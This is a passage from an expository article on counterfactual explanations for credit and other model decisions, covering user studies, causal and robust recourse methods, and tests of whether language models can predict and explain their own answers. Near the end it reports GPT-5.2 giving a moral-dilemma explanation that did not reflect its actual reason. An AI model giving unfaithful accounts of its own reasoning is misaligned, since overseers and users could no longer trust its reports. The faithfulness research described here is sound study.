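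Kuhl and colleagues think the nearest changes may have been easier to compare with what the player had just done. They also point out that someone who knows nothing about aliens cannot recognise a plausible diet. A loan applicant knows which changes are realistic, so the result should not be taken as evidence against using plausible counterfactuals in credit decisions. The experiment had no group without explanations, but in a separate study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), the same researchers report that players shown the nearest counterfactuals did better than players shown no explanation. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl describes a further experiment in which "upward" counterfactuals, which show how to do better, were associated with better performance.

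### Applying again after a refusal

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the applicant's situation. Participants played career counsellors for students whom a model had refused an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. The student was struggling to pay rent, so the aim was to get them accepted as soon as possible, and participants earned a larger bonus the sooner they succeeded.

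Some students received a counterfactual with their refusal, which was the nearest set of star ratings that the model would accept. Others received reason codes, a list of the three most important skills in order. The model's inputs did not include the timetable or the rent. In half of the tasks, the timetable let students finish the courses recommended by the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although another combination would have taken two.

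| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, suitable timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, unsuitable timetable | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The 100 participants got about as many students accepted with counterfactuals as with reason codes, so the experiment found no evidence for the main promised benefit of counterfactuals. With the unsuitable timetable, participants made significantly slower plans when given counterfactuals. Most followed the recommended courses closely, whereas those given reason codes more often weighed the skills against the time. Barocas and colleagues had raised this concern, arguing that a bank cannot know which change suits an applicant. Still, 74% of participants said they preferred the counterfactuals.

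The experimenters made the timetable unsuitable on purpose, and only one of the seven successful combinations of courses fitted into two semesters. The experiment shows that a counterfactual can lead people away from a better option, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The reason codes were also more helpful than those in many refusal letters, because they ranked the skills by their weight in the model rather than by how far the applicant fell below average.

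In a second experiment, with 100 people, Upadhyay and colleagues compared reason codes, which only list features, with feature attributions, which also score them, and found no significant improvement. They did not test attributions directly against counterfactuals. In a third experiment, with 102 people, they offered two counterfactuals instead of one. This got more students accepted than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was unsuitable. Offering several options, as DiCE does, helps only if one of them fits the person's circumstances.

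People don't always want the nearest option. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the counterfactual chosen by proximity in only 64% of cases. In a larger study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven qualities such as feasibility and trust. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses a similar design with 85 counterfactuals. Such ratings show what people like, but given the results for SafeLimit and the internships, they are a poor substitute for measuring what people can do.

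### When the model is wrong

Explanations could also help people notice that a model is bad. Celar and Byrne tested this by reversing every verdict and explanation from their two apps, so that drinking less alcohol supposedly put a person over the limit. In one experiment, 184 people predicted the apps' verdicts, and in another, 186 people made their own decisions.

Participants in the alcohol version rated the explanations as much less helpful than participants in the chemical version did, presumably because they could see that the explanations were absurd. But their predictions matched the app's verdicts only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants who realised that the app was always wrong could have predicted it well by reversing their own judgements, but apparently few did. Counterfactual and causal explanations did not differ significantly in helpfulness or in their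 effect on accuracy. Celar and Byrne never asked participants directly whether the app was faulty. Also, an app that is always wrong should be easier to recognise as faulty than one that errs occasionally.

Other results are mixed. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Chew in which clinicians and laypeople relied less on an AI system's wrong assessments when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. Warren and colleagues cite a study about insulin doses in which contrastive rules made people feel they understood the system better but did not improve their predictions. The participants also tended to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong.

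More trust is an improvement only when it is warranted. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise people's reported trust in any of three classifiers, and they lowered it for the most accurate one. People distrusted the worst classifier regardless of the explanation. For experts, a sensible-looking explanation may matter more than a faithful one. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared 22 students with 22 doctors and found that laypeople's trust was linked to the explanation's faithfulness, while experts' trust was linked to its agreement with professional knowledge.

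### When two explanations disagree

LIME and SHAP can return different lists of important features for the same refusal. In a survey reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 14 of 19 practitioners said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their work. The survey cannot show whether disagreement makes anyone's decisions better or worse.

No published experiment seems to have measured how people respond to conflicting explanations of the same decision. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) comes closest. Its 160 participants judged whether 20 reviews were real or deceptive. They saw the same AI predictions with different explanations, some of which argued against the prediction. Those explanations conflicted over which answer was right, whereas LIME and SHAP explanations conflict over why the model gave its answer. The two counterfactuals in the internship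 experiment did not conflict, because following either one would have got the student accepted.

SafeLimit would be easy to adapt for this purpose. Each participant could read two explanations of each verdict. For half of the participants, the two explanations would name the same main feature, and for the other half they would name different ones. Participants' predictions for new people would show whether the disagreement confused them, and their ratings would show whether it made them more cautious about the app.

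## Whether the change still works once the applicant makes it

In the experiments with games and internships, the model stayed the same and participants could make a change by choosing it. But a refused applicant may need a year or more to follow the bank's advice. Meanwhile, her other circumstances and the bank's model can change.

The invented bank has told its applicant that it would have accepted her with no missed payments and an income of 52 (in thousands). Those values give a score of exactly 0, the lowest score the bank accepts. If she clears the missed payment but reaches an income of only 51.5, her score is −0.025 and the bank refuses her again.

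### When one change causes another

Suppose she gets the higher income by moving to a new job. Her years in the job fall from two to zero, which lowers her score by 0.4 points, to −0.4. She has done everything in the letter and the bank still refuses her. In a new job she would have needed an income of 60. The search does not account for this because it changes each entry separately.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for actions instead of altered applications. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature. The equation calculates the feature's value from the features that cause it and from background factors particular to the person. An action is an intervention that sets some features to new values, and the equations determine what happens to the others. The best advice is the cheapest action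 $A$ that leads to an application $x^A$ that the bank's model $f$ accepts:

$$\arg\min_A\ \mathrm{cost}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x^A)=\text{accept}.$$

Finding $x^A$ takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from her present application.
2. Set the features she acts on to their new values.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on them, keeping the background factors the same.

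If the background factors simply add to the effect of the causes, a feature that she does not act on becomes

$$x_i^A=x_i+g_i(\text{new values of its causes})-g_i(\text{old values of its causes}),$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's equation.

In one of their examples, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches \$225,000. An applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$25,000 could qualify with a salary of \$100,000 if her balance stayed the same. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to \$85,000 also adds \$3,000 to her balance, which is enough to qualify. The raise in the ordinary counterfactual is two and a half times as large as she needs. For the invented bank's applicant, the side effect goes the other way, so the change in the ordinary counterfactual is too small.

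Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following a counterfactual leads to the application it describes only if the changed features have no effect on any others. They mention the applicant's problem, that a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment, but leave such actions to later work. One solution would be to add "changes job" to the causal model as a cause of both features. The search could then compare a raise of 12 from her present employer with a new job that pays 60.

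They tested the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow \$1,938, the ordinary counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 refused applicants, ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than causal advice when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures assume that the causal equations, which they fitted to the data by linear regression, are right.

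### The causal model is rarely known

Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is "rarely known", but argue that ordinary counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption: that no feature affects another, or that people can prevent such effects without effort. This is a fair argument, but a wrong causal model can still give bad advice.

A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), shows that no amount of data solves this in general. If the changed features affect others, only someone who knows the true equations can guarantee the result. Suppose half of all people have savings, whether or not they have taken a budgeting course. The course may have no effect on anyone, or it may make savers stop saving and everyone else start. Surveys and even randomised experiments would give the same figures in both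 cases, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. But the course would help an applicant with no savings only in the second case.

To measure how much such errors matter, Karimi and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven features, so that they knew the true equations. With a linear classifier, advice based on the true equations always worked, while advice based on fitted linear equations worked for only 19% of applicants. The changes recommended using the fitted equations were almost as large on average, at 15.4 compared with 15.8 for the true equations. Many of the failures were probably near misses, since advice that keeps the change as small as possible stops exactly at the decision boundary. With two other kinds of classifier, advice based on the fitted equations worked for 80% and 94% of applicants.

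Their remedy is to treat the equations as uncertain and require a margin:

$$E\bigl[f(x^A)\bigr]-\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}\bigl[f(x^A)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0.5.$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability of the good outcome, and the average and standard deviation are over both the possible background factors and the equations that fit the data. With $\gamma=2.5$, one version of this method worked for every simulated applicant with all three classifiers. For the linear classifier, it raised the cost to 18.0. The method still needs a correct diagram of which features affect which and assumes there are no hidden common causes.

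A bank could avoid the worst mistakes without a full set of causal equations. It already knows that changing jobs resets an applicant's years in the job, so it could write "if you stay in your present job" in the letter.

### The world can drift while the model stays the same

Even correct causal advice takes time to carry out. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) keep the classifier fixed and let people's features follow trends over time. They add the advised change to the value the feature would otherwise have had at a later date. For example, the applicant might negotiate the raise of 12 but lose overtime worth 3. Her income would then be 49 and her score −0.15.

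Time can also help. If clearing the missed payment takes a year and she stays in her job, she will have worked there for three years and will need an income of only 48. The best advice therefore depends on when she will apply again.

In simulations, De Toni and colleagues found that advice failed more often the stronger the trend was, even with methods designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant's data. They also prove that no method can find the best individual advice in advance unless the future is fully deterministic, because present data do not reveal future chance events. Their algorithm searches for advice that should work on average at a chosen date. It needs a forecast of how the features will develop, and its advice is less reliable when that forecast is inaccurate.

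### How robust methods imagine the next model

Now suppose the applicant keeps her job and follows the advice exactly, but the bank has retrained its model. The weights are the same, but the constant has fallen from −3 to −3.2. Her new application scores −0.2, so the bank refuses her. If the bank had told her to earn 56 instead of 52, and she had done so, it would have approved her even after retraining.

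*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) reported that such failures can happen when lenders update their models with later data, data from another place or corrected data. It also proved a trade-off between the size of the advised change and the risk that the advice will fail after an update. But the margin needed depends on which future models are possible. For example, an income of 56 is enough for a constant of −3.2 but not for −3.3. Methods for robust counterfactuals, which are meant to stay valid when the model changes, differ mainly in how they represent those possible models.

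ROAR, introduced in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), prepares for the worst model within a limited distance of the present one. If the constant and every weight of a linear score can each move by at most $\delta$, the lowest possible score for an application $x'$ is

$$f(x')-\delta\Bigl(1+\sum_j|x'_j|\Bigr).$$

With income measured in tens of thousands and $\delta=0.02$, an applicant who followed the original advice could score as low as −0.164. An income of about 55.5 would be enough to rule out a refusal under the same assumption. But advice to reach that income would still fail if the constant dropped by 0.2 to −3.2, because the assumption is that no single number changes by more than 0.02.

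For a neural network, ROAR fits a linear approximation with LIME and applies the same idea to that approximation. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) explains that the imagined future models are then centred on the approximation. If LIME approximates the network badly, the advice may fail even on the present model.

RNCE works with the network itself, replacing each weight with an interval, such as the current value plus or minus 0.005, and calculating the range of outputs that these intervals allow. If the lowest output counts as an acceptance, RNCE can certify that the advice holds for every change in the weights within the intervals. For the invented bank's linear score, this gives the same bound as ROAR. The certificate does not cover a network with a different architecture or with weights outside the intervals.

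RobX uses only the present model and does not represent future ones. It makes many small random changes to the proposed application and runs the model on each changed version. It then subtracts the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities from their average. If the result is too low, RobX moves the proposal towards a real training example that passes the test. The method assumes that a retrained model will probably still accept an application if the present model confidently accepts everything near it.

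BetaRCE requires the bank to specify the kinds of retraining it expects. It then trains a sample of models in those ways and counts how many accept the proposal. From this count, it calculates a lower bound on the probability that another model of the same kind would also accept. With 32 models and a requirement of 90% probability at 95% confidence, all 32 must accept. If all probabilities are assumed equally likely beforehand, 32 acceptances give a lower bound of 0.91, while 31 give 0.86.

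*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) presents a newer method that also trains a collection of models, but uses their average predicted probability to train a generator of realistic counterfactuals. The bank sets a minimum $\gamma$ for this average. Kostrzewa and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as the share of models that must agree, but the average can differ from that share. If every model gave the applicant a probability of 0.6, all would accept her, but the average would be only 0.6.

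### The same advice tested on eight kinds of change

The developers of these methods each chose their own changed models for testing, so their published scores are not comparable. *Robust to Which Model Change?*, a September 2026 benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, tested six robust methods on the same model changes. For comparison, it included Wachter and colleagues' search and a nearest-neighbour method.

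They used four datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit (HELOC), and trained five base networks on each. For every base network, they made 25 variants for each of eight kinds of change:

- new random starting weights, called a new initialisation
- bootstrap resampling of the training data
- deleted training records
- added training records
- some wrong labels in the training data
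- different training settings
- a different architecture
- small random changes to the finished network's weights

Each method produced one counterfactual per refused case, which Kostrzewa and Zięba tested on all 200 variants. The table gives the HELOC results, averaged over the eight kinds of change. The second column covers only counterfactuals that were valid for the original network, while the third covers every refused case. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in that feature's median absolute deviation. RBR designs counterfactuals for the least favourable data distribution within a set range, and APΔS tests candidate counterfactuals on versions of the network with small random changes to the weights.

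| Method | Valid advice that survived | Requests with surviving advice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 65.2% | 0.487 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| ROAR with LIME | 92.7% | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.959 |
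| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Ordinary counterfactuals still worked on the changed models only about half the time, although those models' predictions seldom differed from the original's. Across the datasets, bootstrap retraining altered 4.92% of test predictions, more than any other kind of change, while small weight changes altered only 0.95%. Someone who has followed the nearest counterfactual is more exposed to such changes because they are right beside the decision boundary, and most people in the test data are not close to it.

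Whether the advice still works depends heavily on how the model changes. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's advice still worked after small changes to the model's weights, but only 16% did with a new architecture and 11% with a new initialisation. If the new boundaries had shifted at random, about half the advice should still have worked. The 11% figure suggests that the search for a near acceptance tends to find points that one particular network accepts but other networks reject.

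APΔS did much better on HELOC, possibly because it allowed for larger weight changes there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the size of these changes by briefly updating the network on reserved data and measuring how far its weights moved. The largest movement was about 0.008 on the breast cancer data, where the update used 57 records, and almost 0.05 on HELOC, where it used 829. They also tried much larger changes on the breast cancer and diabetes data, based on the differences between independently trained networks, but APΔS then found no advice for any of the few cases they tested. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so the distance between their weights is a poor guide to whether advice will survive retraining.

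RobX was the most reliable method, with at least 99.4% of its advice surviving in every combination of dataset and change. RNCE never fell below 95%, although its certificate covers only tiny weight changes. Both methods require large changes from the applicant. HELOC has 20 features, so a distance of 0.959 is equivalent to changing each one by almost one median absolute deviation. RobX's strict setting raised the distance to 1.367 with no visible gain, since 100.0% of the advice already survived under the balanced setting. The nearest-neighbour method required changes almost as large as RobX's balanced setting but lost 17% of its advice, so distance alone was not enough to make advice survive.

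Leaving out failed advice can make a method look better than it is. On the wine data, 93.1% of ROAR's valid advice survived, but only 72.8% of its advice was valid for the original network. The share of requests that ended with working advice was therefore

$$0.728\times0.931=0.678,$$

or 67.8%, below the 82.0% of the simple nearest-neighbour method. This is where ROAR's dependence on LIME probably hurts it, because advice that is safe for the linear approximation can be wrong for the network.

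A bank should expect worse results than these after a real change in the economy. The added records came from the same dataset as the original ones, so none of the eight changes simulates a recession or a new group of customers. ROAR's developers, however, tested it on data from later periods and other places, and found that its advice stayed valid almost twice as often as advice from the ordinary methods they compared. The benchmark also does not account for the time needed to follow advice, the effects of one feature on another, or whether a person can change a feature at all.

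### Similar applicants, different advice

Advice can also be too sensitive to small differences between applications. The invented bank's linear score doesn't have this problem when the advice is to earn more. Two applicants with incomes of 39 and 40 who are otherwise identical would both need an income of 52 once they had cleared a missed payment. A more complicated model can recommend opposite changes to two similar people.

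Suppose a network accepts loans shorter than 24 months or longer than 60, and gives its lowest score to loans of 30.5 months. A search that gradually raises the score would change a 30-month request to just under 24 months. It would change a 31-month request to just over 60, although 24 is much closer. Both answers are valid, but the second is a local minimum, a solution that no small step can improve.

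Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest lender could exploit this. They trained networks so that a small, fixed change to the application made the search return advice that was much easier to follow. In their illustration, the advice for men and women looks similar at first, so an auditor would see no discrimination. But when the lender changes a man's age by half a year before running the search, he gets much easier advice.

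They tested this with four search methods on German credit data and on data about crime in American communities. The small change cut the distance to the advised point by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 on the credit data and 2.3 to 20.1 on the crime data. In the most extreme case, the average distance from the *original* data fell from 35.31 to 1.76, so the first search had missed solutions about 20 times closer.

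An exact search for the nearest counterfactual could not produce such a gap. An accepted application that is close to one person is also close to anyone with nearly the same data, so two people's distances to their nearest counterfactuals can differ by at most the distance between the two people. The advice could still change if two options were almost equally near.

Slack and colleagues trained their networks to mislead the search, so the figures do not show how often ordinary models treat similar people this differently. The danger is still a good reason to start the search from several places, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage on the crime data fell to 1.2 times. The manipulated network was also less accurate in that test, at 75.3% compared with about 81%. Simpler models and fewer changeable features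 also made the manipulation harder.

### Should the bank honour its old advice?

Robust methods require a larger change from the applicant because the bank is unsure whether its model will change. If the bank tells her to earn 56 thousand and then keeps its model, she has had to earn 4 thousand more than necessary. The bank could instead tell her to earn 52 thousand and promise to honour this for a year. If she applied again within that year, it would run the old model as well as the new one and accept her if the old model did.

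This seems the fairer arrangement in most cases. The bank decides when to retrain and can use past updates to estimate how often its advice fails, while the applicant can do neither. She may also have turned down other options to follow the letter. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera cite a philosophical argument that recourse matters because it supports trust and people's ability to act over time. Recourse can hardly do that if the conditions change after she has met them.

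The main objection to honouring the advice is that the new model may reflect evidence the old one lacked. If the constant fell because many borrowers like her had failed to repay, honouring the advice could leave her with a loan she cannot afford. But retraining does not always add such evidence. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, a new initialisation changed 4.57% of predictions without any change to the data. A refusal that results only from a new seed is a case of predictive multiplicity, and the bank has learned nothing new about the applicant.

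The bank could distinguish the two cases by training several models on the new data with different seeds. If many of them accept her, the bank has little reason to break its promise. If nearly all refuse her, it should look at the new evidence and tell her what has changed.

The bank could also add past advice to the training data, labelled as accepted, so that the new model learns to accept applicants who follow it. Kostrzewa and colleagues object that this alters the training and is impossible if another company manages the model. The added records also describe people who have not yet borrowed anything, so nobody knows whether they would repay. The bank would be training its model on its own earlier predictions as if they were facts.

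A promise to use the old model would protect the applicant if the model is retrained, but not if she changes jobs, because the old model would then also give her −0.4. The letter should therefore tell her that the offer of 52 applies only if she stays with her current employer, and that a new job would have to pay 60.

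## Asking a language model what would have changed its answer

A bank that assessed applications with a language model could skip the search for a counterfactual and ask the model what would have led it to approve the applicant. The reply would take little computation and be in plain language, but the model would usually write it without testing any altered applications. Such a self-generated counterfactual is therefore a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and it can be wrong.

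In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models to edit a text so that their answer to it would change. They then gave the edited text to the same model in a new session to see whether its answer changed. They used a new session because, in the old one, the model might have given the new answer only because the request had just mentioned it. The results depended heavily on the model and the task.

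Such a test measures validity but not proximity. A model could turn almost any refusal into an approval by proposing an applicant with an enormous income and no debts, but the real applicant would learn very little from this. Measuring how far a proposal overshoots requires knowing the smallest change that would alter the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found this change by using tasks small enough to run the model on every possible input.

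### Mapping the boundary first

In the income task, the model is given a person's age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels) and answers whether the person earns more than \$50,000 a year (1,920 possible inputs). In the second task, it answers whether a house costs more than \$1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs). In the third, it answers whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs). The experiment is only about where the model's answers change, so they do not need to be correct.

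After recording the answers to all the inputs, Mayne and colleagues went back to each one and asked the model to revise it so that the answer would have been the opposite. One prompt set no further condition. The other asked for the smallest change that would put the input just across the model's decision boundary, and explained how to measure distance:

$$d(z,z')=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\text{range of feature }k},$$

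where $p$ is the number of features. A distance of 1 is the full span of the data, from one extreme to the other.

Validity here is the share of proposals that change the answer in a fresh context, which Mayne and colleagues could look up in their record of the model's answers. For valid proposals they also calculated the excess distance,

$$d(z,z')-d(z,z^*),$$

where $z^*$ is the nearest input with the opposite answer.

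Suppose the nearest point at which the answer changes for a 30-year-old is age 34 with the same education, a distance of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{4}{79}$, or 0.025. If the model proposes age 50, the distance is 0.127 and the excess is about 0.10. If it proposes 33, the proposal is invalid and has no excess distance, although it missed by only a year. The two measures therefore can't distinguish an invalid proposal close to the boundary from one far from it.

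### Too far or not far enough

The table shows the validity of the proposals. The two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's o3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Income, any change | Income, smallest change | House prices, smallest change | Heart disease, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5% | 50.0% | 14.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 25.3% |
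| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 89.0% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 92.5% | 10.3% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5% | 67.1% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 51.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| o3 | 100% | 49.6% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Average | 97.1% | 36.3% | 19.6% | 27.1% |

When any change was allowed, nearly all the proposals were valid, but they changed the inputs much more than necessary. The average excess distance for o3 was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, or 16% to 50% of the span of the data. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over \$1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any sensible model, including o3, would classify this house as expensive, so the proposal reveals very little about o3's boundary.

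When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, most of the proposed changes were too small to alter it. For a loan applicant, this mistake is worse than proposing too large a change, which takes her extra effort but still gets her the loan.

Averaged over all models and tasks, the proposal was exactly the nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second. Only about 28% of proposals were valid with the second prompt, so just over half of the valid ones were the nearest counterfactual. That share overstates how precise the models were, because many valid proposals came from inputs already next to the boundary, where a tiny change could cross it. For the two DeepSeek models on the income task, asking for the smallest change made the results worse. The 70B version found the nearest counterfactual in 19.7% of cases without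 the request and 4.2% with it.

### Looking for a simpler cause

Mayne and colleagues checked whether these results depended on the wording of the prompts or the choice of distance formula. They used o3 to write 20 versions of each prompt and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B with the house-price data. No version produced proposals that were both valid and close. They also replaced the distance formula with three others, including one that compares the meaning of the two descriptions. With these formulas, 12% to 13% of Llama's proposals were valid, close to the 10% in the main experiment.

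The boundary itself might also move with the wording of the question, so a proposal could be valid for one wording and invalid for another. A test of this ran Llama on the income task with 50 versions of the question and some randomness in its answers. The answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid proposals stayed invalid under all 50 versions. These three checks used only one of the seven models, so they are weaker evidence about the others.

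Some models may have failed because they could not calculate the distance. Given one house and four alternatives, the models that did not write out their reasoning picked the closest alternative in 58% to 72% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. But the reasoning models scored 98% to 100%, and most of the counterfactuals they proposed were still invalid, so poor arithmetic cannot be the main problem for them.

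The best evidence of why the proposals often fail is the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before making them. In 30 examples about house prices, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer. It often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it could not inspect. Mayne and colleagues then gave it a six-step plan in which it had to imagine seeing each candidate in a new session and predict its own answer. It followed the plan, but the validity of its proposals rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and some of its predictions were wrong. They suggest that the usual training methods never reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in another session.

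The bank could get around this problem by running the model on the proposal. If the proposal is valid but far from the original application, the bank can try the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. Five such steps would narrow an initial distance of 0.5 to about 0.016. The result would be close to the boundary along that line, though a smaller change in another direction might also change the answer. The bank would then be relying on a search again, with the model's reply only as its starting point.

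### Why larger models did better on text

A study from September 2026 seems to contradict these results. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models decided whether a film review was positive or negative and, in a task called e-SNLI, whether a statement followed from a short text. The prompts asked for a minimal edit that would change the answer. Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase in validity of about 12 percentage points, after adjusting for task, model family and prompt type.

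Validity rose more slowly than this average among the larger models. On film reviews with the plain prompt, the validity of the Llama models was 3% at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. The last step is about three doublings, which would have added 37 points at the average rate but added only 2.5. The smallest model in the earlier experiment by Mayne and colleagues had 27 billion parameters, so that experiment did not cover the range where size seems to matter most. On their tasks, Gemma 2 27B did better than Llama 3.3 70B in all three columns for the smallest change.

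Size cannot explain the whole difference, though. Llama 3.1 70B produced valid edits for 82% of film reviews and 87% of the e-SNLI texts, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size, produced them for 10% to 25% of cases on the tables when the prompt asked for the smallest change. The tasks are a more likely cause. A model can turn a bad review into a good one using general knowledge of English, because almost everyone agrees on which words are favourable, but general knowledge isn't enough to work out the age at which its own answer about someone's income changes. A valid edit to a review is therefore weaker evidence that the model can predict its own behaviour than a valid edit to a table.

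"Minimal" also meant different things in the two experiments. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the edit kept and how similar the meaning remained, not the distance to the nearest edit that would have changed the answer. They note that their edits need not be the smallest possible. One example in their prompts begins "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience," and the edited version calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. A milder edit might already have changed the answer, so this one could overshoot, as o3's largest house did.

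They also tried having the model first list the words that had determined its answer and then change only some of those. These edits usually stayed closer to the original and more often changed words that human annotators had marked as evidence, so someone judging them by eye might easily prefer them. But they were hardly more likely to change the model's answer. Averaged over all models and both tasks, validity was 63%, compared with 62% for the plain prompt.

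### Using an explanation to predict other answers

A good explanation should also help an observer predict the model's answers to inputs the explanation does not mention. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which it does this. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant's debts are too high, an observer would expect the model to approve the same application with much lower debts. Unlike validity, counterfactual simulatability can be measured for explanations that do not propose a change to the input.

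Hong and Roth (2026) tried this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Their 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The much larger rise in confidence is rather worrying because it came with so little improvement in accuracy.

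Language models that took the volunteers' place seemed to benefit more. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, averaged over explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. But on one type of question, the weaker model had scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than guessing. It could decline to predict, so part of its gain may come from answering more often. The language models' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for testing people.

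A larger test by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and the two questions in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers with and without the explanation. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

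$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. On this scale, the volunteers in Hong and Roth's test improved by about 5%, though that test used different questions and models.

To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, the researchers replaced its explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly in every family, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. Self-knowledge therefore seems to add something, but about nine tenths of the benefit comes from information that an outside model could also supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

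Some explanations mislead the predictors, even though explanations help on average. The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it was following the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle could not have been its whole reason.

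These results fit the levelling-off on film reviews. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. All 18 models date from 2025, so the percentages may differ for newer models.

### Training for explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a training goal. They train a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, as follows:

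1. Make two versions of a question. In one set of experiments, the first version contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer, and the second does not.
2. Run the model on both and save its chain of thought for the first.
3. Show that chain of thought and the answer to another language model, the simulator, and have it predict the answer to the second version.
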